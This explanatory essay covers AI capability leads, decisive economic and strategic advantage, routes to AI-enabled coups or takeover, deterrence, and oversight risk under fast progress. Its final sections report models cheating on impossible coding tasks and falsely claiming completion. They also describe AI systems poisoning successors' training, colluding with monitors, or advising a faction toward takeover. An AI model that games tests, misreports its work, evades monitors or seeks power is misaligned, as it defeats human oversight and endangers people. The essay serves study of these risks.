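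In the same review, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his argument, conceding that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the leader's 30 secret ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

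Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the slip road three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car is still three seconds ahead at full speed. This represents the case where every project makes all its discoveries itself. If nine-tenths of the acceleration instead comes from a wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for public research that both projects can use. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

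So the opening example of a constant three-month lead is accurate only if research speeds up inside the leading projects. This happens in a software intelligence explosion, where each company's own AI does most of its research. If the speed-up comes mainly from published research, or from AI tools that anyone can buy, the gap in ideas stays about the same while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He still expected leaks to speed up less than AI research, but no longer knew whether that would offset the shrinking lead.

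A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, a shrinking lead in time would hurt the leader less than it seems to, because its technology would be as far ahead as before. But the leader would not have gained ground, and it would have less time to use its advantage before rivals reached the same level.

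### When an economic lead feeds itself

Neither man in this exchange could measure whether leads grow faster than they wear off. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models both processes mathematically. It uses "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which an early lead in AI compounds until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The term covers only economic capacity, so a country could have such an advantage without the means or the wish to dominate anyone by force.

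Sytsma models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in their chips, data centres and energy supply. He measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. In simplified notation, his equations are:

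growth of technology gap = head start + *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

growth of deployment gap = head start + *c* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap − hardware penalty

growth of hardware gap = head start + *e* × income gap − *f* × hardware gap

The head-start terms represent advantages the leader starts with, such as better laboratories or looser regulation, and they fade after a set period. The hardware penalty applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its chips can run. In that case, *b* multiplies the deployment the chips can support.

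The income gap equals the sum of the technology and deployment gaps if investment responds quickly. If investment responds slowly, 70 per cent of that sum appears at once and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range tested | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Whether a technology gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Rates at which research loses value; estimates of a software intelligence explosion |
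| *b* | How much wider use improves AI | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| *c* | How much better AI widens use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| *d* | How quickly a deployment gap closes | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
| *e* | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of national output |
| *f* | How quickly a hardware gap closes | 0.10 to 0.37 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |

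If *a* is negative, the follower tends to catch up through imitation and its own research. A value of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years. If *a* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build even better AI. Within the ranges in the table, any positive value of *a* makes the gaps grow without limit.

Gaps can also grow when *a* is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when *b* × *c* is larger than the size of *a* multiplied by *d*. The leader's companies learn from using AI widely, the improved AI wins more users, and the follower cannot catch up fast enough to stop the cycle. In one of Sytsma's examples, *b* and *c* are both 0.9, while the technology and deployment gaps each tend to close at a rate of 0.2. The gaps widen rapidly because *b* × *c* is 0.81, while the product of the two closing rates is only 0.04.

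If hardware is scarce, the gaps grow when *b* × *e* is larger than |*a*| × (*f* − *e*). The leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI, learns more from it and earns more. A chip shortage holds the leader back at first, but the follower has less income to overcome it, so scarcity can end up protecting the leader. If *a* is −0.15 and everything else is at the middle of its range, the first product is 0.026 and the second is 0.028, so a slightly higher rate of investment would turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it does not affect whether the gaps grow.

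#### Where the upper limit of 0.5 comes from

The results depend heavily on how large *a* can be, and no past technology offers a precedent for a positive value. Sytsma takes his upper limit from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. They also suggest that automation could speed this up by a factor of three to six. Sytsma uses a factor of four, so the leader gains an extra three times 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting difference between the blocs after imitation and leaks:

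0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The figure of one half for algorithms' share of progress has some support from studies that attribute 40 to 60 per cent of recent AI progress to better algorithms. The figure of a quarter for how much of the speed-up lasts is an assumption. If a tenth lasted, the limit would be about 0.2, and if half did, about 1.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, but a follower three months behind would get the same speed-up three months later. In the calculation, the leader pulls further ahead by a fixed amount each year, whereas in the first equation that amount is *a* multiplied by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. At a hundredfold gap, an *a* of 0.5 makes the technology gap grow more than four times as fast as the estimate behind that value justifies.

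#### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of four head-start lengths and either fast or slow investment. Each run covered 20 years. He drew most of the other quantities at random from within their ranges, treating all values as equally likely and the quantities as independent. He then counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which is equivalent to growing about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

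| Length of head start | Gaps shrink (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

The length of the head start affects how large a growing gap becomes within 20 years, but it barely changes how often gaps shrink, because that depends on the feedback that remains after the head start has faded. In the remaining runs, where the gaps were growing but had not reached a hundredfold, the leader's income at the end was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

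Overall, 51 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap. The ranges largely determine this figure, so it is not an estimate of how likely such a gap is. Five-eighths of the range for *a* is positive, so about 2,500 runs were bound to diverge from the start. If the upper limit were 0.1 instead of 0.5, only a quarter of the range would be positive.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology (a positive *a*). Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the cycle between deployment and better technology drove only 2, mostly because deployment soon ran into hardware limits. About 78 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, after about ten years on average, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others, which took longer. In this model, an economic lead can become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion, but rarely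 within 20 years.

#### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and tested two sets of countermeasures, each starting when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each set prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

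| Cause of the growing gap | Countermeasure | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-reinforcing technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Other feedback | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Other feedback | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When technology was self-reinforcing, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average in the runs where it didn't prevent the gap. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but strong denial still succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Followers did much better under other kinds of feedback, though those figures come from only about 80 runs.

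A follower may also be unable to carry out these policies. Denial works only for a country that controls something the leader needs. At present the United States, usually seen as the leader, is using denial against China by restricting its access to advanced chips, which widens the gap. A bloc that included the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and Korean firms in the chip supply chain would have far more power to slow a leader than one without them.

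Sytsma's two actors are whole economies, which limits how much we can learn from the model about a single AI company. A company has no citizen workforce or economy-wide investment rate, and it has to buy most of its inputs from others. Sytsma also assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, and he leaves out misaligned systems, misuse and loss of control. The model therefore describes how far one bloc might pull ahead if its AI did what people wanted. It also leaves out alliances against the leader, and its followers don't try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if they did, fewer gaps would grow, and the growing ones would level off at a large but finite size.

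### How far ahead the leaders are

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of the RAND study of the same name, notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's lead in semiconductors both eroded. AI seemed to follow the same pattern in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. But a follower with equally good AI may still have fewer chips to run it on and fewer businesses using it. Published comparisons between models therefore measure only part of the gap between their developers.

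By that measure, leads are short. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, and the second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer than any one model's, because the company may replace its own model at the top. Still, if the best company were seven weeks ahead of the next and progress were ten times faster than today, its lead would equal about 1.3 years of progress at today's pace.

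Epoch AI also compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The lag between them shows how soon a capability becomes available to nearly everyone with enough chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average. Since January 2026, the average lag has been four months, or 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI says is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

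The lag varies with the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In a test of how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. The lead in an ability that matters for power, such as hacking, can therefore be longer than the lead on a general index.

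Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on widely known questions. This is harder when the questions are private. *How far behind are open models* compares results on both kinds of test and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, a measured lag of four months would really be closer to eight. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

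A follower can also have a short lag even when it is much less capable than the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates lags from a different index, by Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago the leaders passed the follower's current level. The time the follower will take to reach 60 depends on its future speed, and will be longer than 3.4 months if progress is accelerating for the leader alone.

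#### Leads that nobody outside can see

All these comparisons date a model from its public release. By then, the company may have been using it internally for months while testing it for safety or making it cheaper to run. If every company waits equally long, the delays cancel out. But if the leader waits four months and its rival releases at once, a public lead of four months is actually eight. Release dates can also overstate the lead, if a cautious rival holds its models back longer than the leader does.

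The leader will probably delay releasing its models for longer as AI takes over research, because a model that can do research is worth more to its owner when competitors cannot use it. Selling access brings in money, but it also lets rivals use the model in their own research or train their systems on its answers. The leader could release a weaker version and keep the strongest one for itself. Its position in public rankings would then reveal little about how advanced its research is. Kokotajlo imagined this as a "quiet" phase.

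If the leading developers stopped releasing their best work, this would also slow their followers. Followers are only a few months behind partly because they can study and imitate what the leaders release, so without those releases the short lags of recent years may not last. The faster research moves, the more progress is hidden by a release delay of any given length.

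## When a capability gap is enough to seize control

The size of the capability gap needed to seize control depends on the target. Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at Forethought, asks whether a few people could use superhuman AI to take power over "a country, or even the world". To take one country from within, plotters have to gain and keep command of its government and armed forces. Overpowering every other state requires a decisive strategic advantage over countries whose armies the plotters do not command, including some with nuclear weapons.

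### One country or the whole world

Plotters inside a country may need a much smaller capability gap because they can use what the state has already built, including an army that obeys them or doesn't intervene. Nuclear weapons also offer little protection against them, since a government cannot credibly threaten to bomb its own capital.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses the insider's advantage in a formula:

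competence = (*I* × *K* × *C*) + (*K* × *C*) + *C*

Luuk's formula calculates competence, the ability to produce large effects in the world, from intelligence (*I*), knowledge relevant to the task (*K*) and control (*C*), meaning the actions that someone's position, permissions and tools allow. Each input runs from 0 to 1. A system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.1 reaches a competence of only 0.3, while a ruler with a control score of 0.9 reaches at least 0.9 even with no intelligence or knowledge. Control dominates because Luuk built the formula that way, and he does not claim that it is a measured law. As evidence, he points to leaders of ordinary ability who have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state.

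The early atomic age shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's reading guide, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace found the idea plausible for the United States, but thought a small group within the bomb project would have struggled to do the same.

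A small group might get further by taking the leading country first. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson argues that a leading country could become economically dominant only if it kept its technology from spreading. A democracy would find that hard, because its companies compete to sell abroad and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing friendly countries. A group that had staged a coup could order obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and could then block any sale that helped a rival. If the country became much more powerful than all others combined, its rulers would in practice govern the world. But according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain stable internally.

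### Six conditions for a fast seizure of power

Luuk breaks the argument for a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions, T1 to T6. He uses "fast" to mean within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" to mean months to years.

| Condition | What a fast seizure requires | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent system exists | People who expect rivals to sabotage the project first |
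| T2 | The system already knows enough, or else T3 must hold | People who would keep critical knowledge out of its reach |
| T3 | The system quickly learns whatever it lacks | People who think physical experiments take too long |
| T4 | The system quickly turns knowledge into control | People who rely on divided authority, strong rivals or nuclear deterrence |
| T5 | Control and knowledge together are enough for catastrophic power | Hardly anyone, since Luuk builds this into his definitions |
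| T6 | The system soon uses that power to cause a catastrophe | People who expect it to be aligned, or to gain more from trade than from conquest |

Luuk's chain is about an AI system acting on its own. If people command the system, T6 depends on both what they want and what the AI will agree to do.

Luuk describes three routes through the chain. In the first, a dangerous system, such as an automated arsenal, already exists behind a weak barrier. In the second, the whole contest is digital, so learning and gaining control both happen at computer speed. The third requires new physical technology, and Luuk expects T3 to fail on that route.

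The conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but a seizure of power does not have to be fast in Luuk's sense, as long as it succeeds before rivals catch up or intervene. With a six-month lead, a three-month plan could work, but a three-year plan would fail unless the leader found a way to extend its lead.

### Cyber operations and persuasion

Cyber operations need the least physical preparation. An AI system can try an attack, see the result and try again within seconds, so both T3 and T4 could hold. Some people expect the first superintelligence to dominate, and they hope or fear that such attacks could disable a rival's ability to retaliate. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated armies would make a successful attack more consequential, because an attacker who broke into one could take command of it as well as disarm its owner.

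Physical and institutional barriers limit what a more capable attacker can do. If a step requires two officers to turn separate keys, an intruder cannot complete it over a network. Luuk recommends barriers of this kind for any action that could be catastrophic. He rejects the premise that every complex system has a flaw that gives a superintelligence full control, because the attacker would have to find the flaw, reach it and exploit it before the defenders responded. *Against racing to AGI* adds some historical grounds for doubt, pointing out that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have seen few very damaging cyberattacks. But people planned those attacks, so they are weak evidence about what a far more capable attacker could do.

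An AI system can also spread persuasive messages at digital speed, but the people it targets still have to act. Luuk thinks the main question is whether one persuaded person can hand over decisive authority alone. If several people must approve a transfer through separate channels, deceiving one is not enough. Institutions without such rules would be much easier to capture, and an AI system could try thousands of them at once.

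Good strategy can make a small force much more powerful by winning it allies. Participants in the 2014 reading group debated the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which Cortés and Pizarro each began with a few hundred men. Sceptics answered that disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo later replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and is in charge by the end. Such a war would take time. Cortés needed about two years, which is longer than most current leads in AI.

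### Weapons research

AI can develop theories, designs and simulations digitally, but building and testing a new weapon takes physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates how much this would slow technology as a whole. On a simple model of research, fitting a century of progress into a decade takes a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows 10-million-fold, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

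Even that pace might not give the leader overwhelming weapons, because a six-month lead would equal only five years of ordinary progress, far less than the 30 years Kokotajlo uses as a yardstick for conquest. Progress would be faster than average in fields that depend on mathematics and simulation, and slower in those that need slow experiments.

Luuk used a simulation to examine how far intelligence can shorten the wait. An agent picks ideas to test from a list. With probability β (beta) it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are good, the chance that the next test succeeds is

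β + (1 − β) × *r*

He sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If a quarter of the ideas are good, the superintelligent agent finds them about 2.8 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, it finds them about 8.3 times as fast, and its advantage never exceeds ninefold. Each test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. When physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

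Luuk also added ten steps that required slow outside approval. In the digital setting, this cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The superintelligent agent still finished first, but it spent a larger share of its time waiting than the ordinary agent did because it wasted less time on bad ideas.

These results follow closely from the assumptions. The ninefold ceiling comes from the choice of β = 0.1 for ordinary researchers, and the nearly hundredfold gap between the settings comes mostly from the difference in test times. In the model, intelligence only helps an agent choose from an existing list, one test at a time. A better researcher might also think of better ideas, design one experiment that answers several questions, or run many experiments in parallel. The simulation therefore illustrates why clever choices cannot remove a necessary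 wait, but it does not show how many such waits a new weapon would involve.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could infer a lot from very little evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most useful experiments, and could reuse old data. Luuk answers that predictions still need confirmation, citing the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964 but experimenters detected only in 2012. Testing a weapon rarely requires a machine as large as a particle collider, but a government would still want strong evidence that its missile defences worked before staking its survival on them.

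### Industrial growth

A leader could also become dominant by producing far more than everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this rapid, self-reinforcing growth an industrial explosion. It begins when AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour, so that factories can build more factories without waiting for workers. The designs and robot software are digital, so they can be scaled up faster than construction, mining, energy and chip production.

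The first doublings could take years. High-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years and devoted three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a more optimistic calculation, in which a robot that cost $100,000 and worked five times the hours of an employee earning $50,000 could pay for itself in under six months. The robot would have to match the employee's skill, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They mention fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week, as a hint of how fast growth might eventually become.

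In Davidson's simplest model of one country outgrowing the world, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. A bloc that starts with 60 per cent of world output would reach 90 per cent after growing 16-fold, while the rest of the world grew less than threefold. The United States has about a quarter of world output and would first have to pass half, which Davidson considers plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

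A leader that cut others off would hurt its own economy, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A leader could instead separate from its partners gradually. But most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable when helping foreign firms build robots abroad. These robots would be spread around the world from the start, so Davidson is unsure whether the leader could pull away.

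A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that secrets would become easier to keep once AI systems had replaced the people who know them. In the commenter's view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. Attacks and embargoes are the most likely responses from a frightened rival, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

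A single company would have even less time. Davidson imagines one that has acquired $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on leading AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its machines and buildings every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would mean the company needed almost nine years. He later called faster doubling more plausible, because a company could begin its expansion after a software intelligence explosion. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene while it built industry that it could put to military use.

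An economic lead might not last once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. The leader could stay ahead by claiming resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

### Would rivals and trade prevent domination?

Some critics doubt that anyone will be able to overpower everyone else. Wealth, military strength and business revenue are very unequally distributed, yet a single person, country or company rarely holds more than four-fifths of the total. These critics expect many AI systems with different goals to compete. They think the systems would get better at acting as one gradually, which would give people time to respond. This is an objection to T4 in Luuk's chain.

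The critics also dispute T6. War destroys resources and the attacker may lose, so even a very powerful AI might do better by getting rich through legal trade. It also gains little by defeating people who are too weak to threaten it.

Defenders of the concept reply that humans dominate other species far more completely than any company dominates its market. Copies of the same AI may share the same goals. A system that expects to lose its advantage soon has a reason to act before it does, and the losses from a war could be tiny compared with the value of permanently controlling the world's resources. People with the power to take property have also often taken it.

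The argument from past distributions is much weaker against control of a single country than against world domination, because many rulers have controlled nearly all the armed force in their own states. The argument also relies on periods when no competitor's abilities grew tenfold while everyone else's stayed the same.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a government's bid to win the race could also fail because a rival steals its AI system before the system becomes decisive. The paper says AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping the best-resourced state attackers requires the fifth. Better AI could help companies defend themselves, but nobody knows whether it will benefit attackers or defenders more. A government also cannot hold a decisive advantage if it loses control of its own AI, which becomes more likely when progress is very fast.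 This is a good reason for governments not to race, but it is less reassuring about the total risk, since the AI might gain the power instead.

### Nuclear deterrence and better defences

A nuclear-armed state can threaten to destroy an attacker even if it is losing in every other way. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI could weaken this threat by finding missiles and submarines or disabling the systems that command them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that "the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He expects that better sensors will improve missile defence and that robot factories will build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

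An attacker would need to stop almost all of a nuclear-armed rival's warheads. If 300 survived a first strike and the defences stopped 99 per cent of them, three would still get through. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, and building thousands of interceptors per missile would require the industrial explosion to be well under way. Deterrence could therefore outlast a lead of a few months unless a cyberattack disabled the rival's weapons first. A state that expected such a defence to defeat its deterrent might also strike while it still could. A country could avoid these problems by outgrowing its rivals economically instead of attacking them.

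Other technologies might favour defenders too. AI can repair software flaws as well as exploit them. Societies can prepare for engineered diseases with germ-killing ultraviolet light, protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens. But someone has to manufacture and install these defences before an attack, and the leader would have first access to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that drone swarms currently cost much less to build than to stop. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, so slow progress in robotics would limit a leader whose advantage was mostly in software.

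### Striking the leader first

Rivals can act before the leader becomes too strong to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm all others, so they expect states to stop one another from building it. They call this arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres. MAIM challenges T1 because the superintelligence would never exist.

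Critics doubt that this could work for long. *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers would eventually no longer need the enormous data centres that make good targets. Companies would also strengthen their security, possibly by using large numbers of AI systems to look for flaws. If sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left, and an attack on the wrong building could start a nuclear war. Every major state would also have to believe in advance that its rivals saw the danger and would act on it.

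Supporters can answer that MAIM only has to allow time for safety research and agreements. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while, but leaves open whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than an unrestrained race. Pre-emption would do less to prevent a coup within a nuclear-armed country, because foreign governments would have to attack that country to stop the plotters and might not learn of the plot until it had succeeded.

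## How speed and a single leader affect the risk of AI takeover

A large capability gap leads to an AI takeover only if the systems on the stronger side are misaligned and nobody stops them. Fast progress makes it harder to find and correct misalignment in time. If there is a single leader, no one else has comparable AI that could detect or resist the leader's systems, although the leader may also have more time to be careful.

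### Less time and fewer people

Suppose a company builds a new generation of AI every six months and needs three months to find and correct a serious fault. At today's pace, it finishes the repair before the next generation arrives. If progress were ten times faster, it would build a new generation every 18 days and would have five more by the time it corrected the first. AI could speed up repairs too, so the company falls behind only if repairs speed up less than research does.

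As AI takes over research, people also have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that people would then depend on AI to oversee AI, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, for instance by choosing training data that gives them its own goals.

Even AI systems that are not plotting anything could mislead the people who rely on them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next one is safe. They worry more about a safety assessment that looks convincing but is wrong than about researchers finding no way to align the next generation, because in that case the researchers would at least know they had failed.

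Capability researchers can usually measure success directly, but safety researchers cannot test whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Developers also train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Current models already make cruder errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished.

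Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their combined evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of five checks has a one-in-ten chance of missing a misaligned system. All five will miss it one time in 100,000 if the checks are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail in the same cases.

In a fast takeoff, people may check each generation of AI less carefully, even if there are no more generations than in a slow one. If each of ten generations has a 1 per cent chance of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If haste raises the chance to 5 per cent per generation, the total is about 40 per cent. Slower progress would lower the risk only if people used the extra time to improve their checks, because spending longer on tests with the same blind spot would achieve little.

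### No comparable AI outside the leader

If one project is far ahead, the only AI systems as capable as its best model are copies or close relatives of that model. If these are used to monitor it, they may share its faults or cooperate with it. Weaker systems can also monitor it, but they may not understand what it is doing. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the others, and this applies to a misaligned AI as much as to a government.

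A rival with equally capable AI could audit the leader's systems, investigate suspicious activity or defend other organisations against an attack. An audit would require access that companies rarely give their competitors, but the rival could defend its own networks and help governments defend theirs without the leader's permission. The rival's AI would be less useful if both companies had trained their systems on similar data by similar methods, because the systems might then have the same faults.

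With several developers, a misaligned system could arise in more places. A single leader concentrates the danger in one project, which is an advantage if that project is unusually careful.

### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is six months ahead can stop for six months to study its latest system and still be level with its nearest rival when it resumes. If it were only two weeks ahead, the same pause would leave it more than five months behind.

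The leading company could also slow down without stopping. Davidson and Houlden assume that halving the number of AI researchers working on capabilities slows progress by only a fifth. In that case, a company with a six-month lead could move half of its AI researchers to safety for about two and a half years before a rival advancing at a constant pace caught up. If safety work also took so many chips that capabilities advanced at half speed, the rival would catch up in a year.

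Faster progress widens the capability gap between the leading AI and its competitors without lengthening the lead in time. A misaligned leading AI therefore becomes more dangerous, and its developers get no extra time to correct it.

An AI developer with a close competitor can't pause for long without falling behind. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *AI #195*.

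Competitors may also copy one another's risky choices. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of "looped" Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If companies followed such a standard, even close rivals could be cautious without falling behind.

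A long lead does not guarantee caution. The leader may not know how far ahead it is, or may prefer to extend its lead. It may also withhold a dangerous model from customers, which prevents them from misusing it, but continue to use it for research, where it can still influence its successors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources believe the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Their fears concern models that the public has never used, and are not a measurement of the risk.

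### How far AI can speed up safety research

If AI accelerates safety research as much as capability research, fast progress need not reduce the amount of safety research done before AI reaches a given level of capability. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

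In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a wider range of problems (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They built automated researchers with Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to correct in much smaller models. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

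Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others. Chen and colleagues did not allow them to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the tests. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

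For each test, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 per cent would have closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also kept one test for each fault hidden from the automated researchers.

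The highest-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden tests. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The new methods also reduced nearly every fault in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

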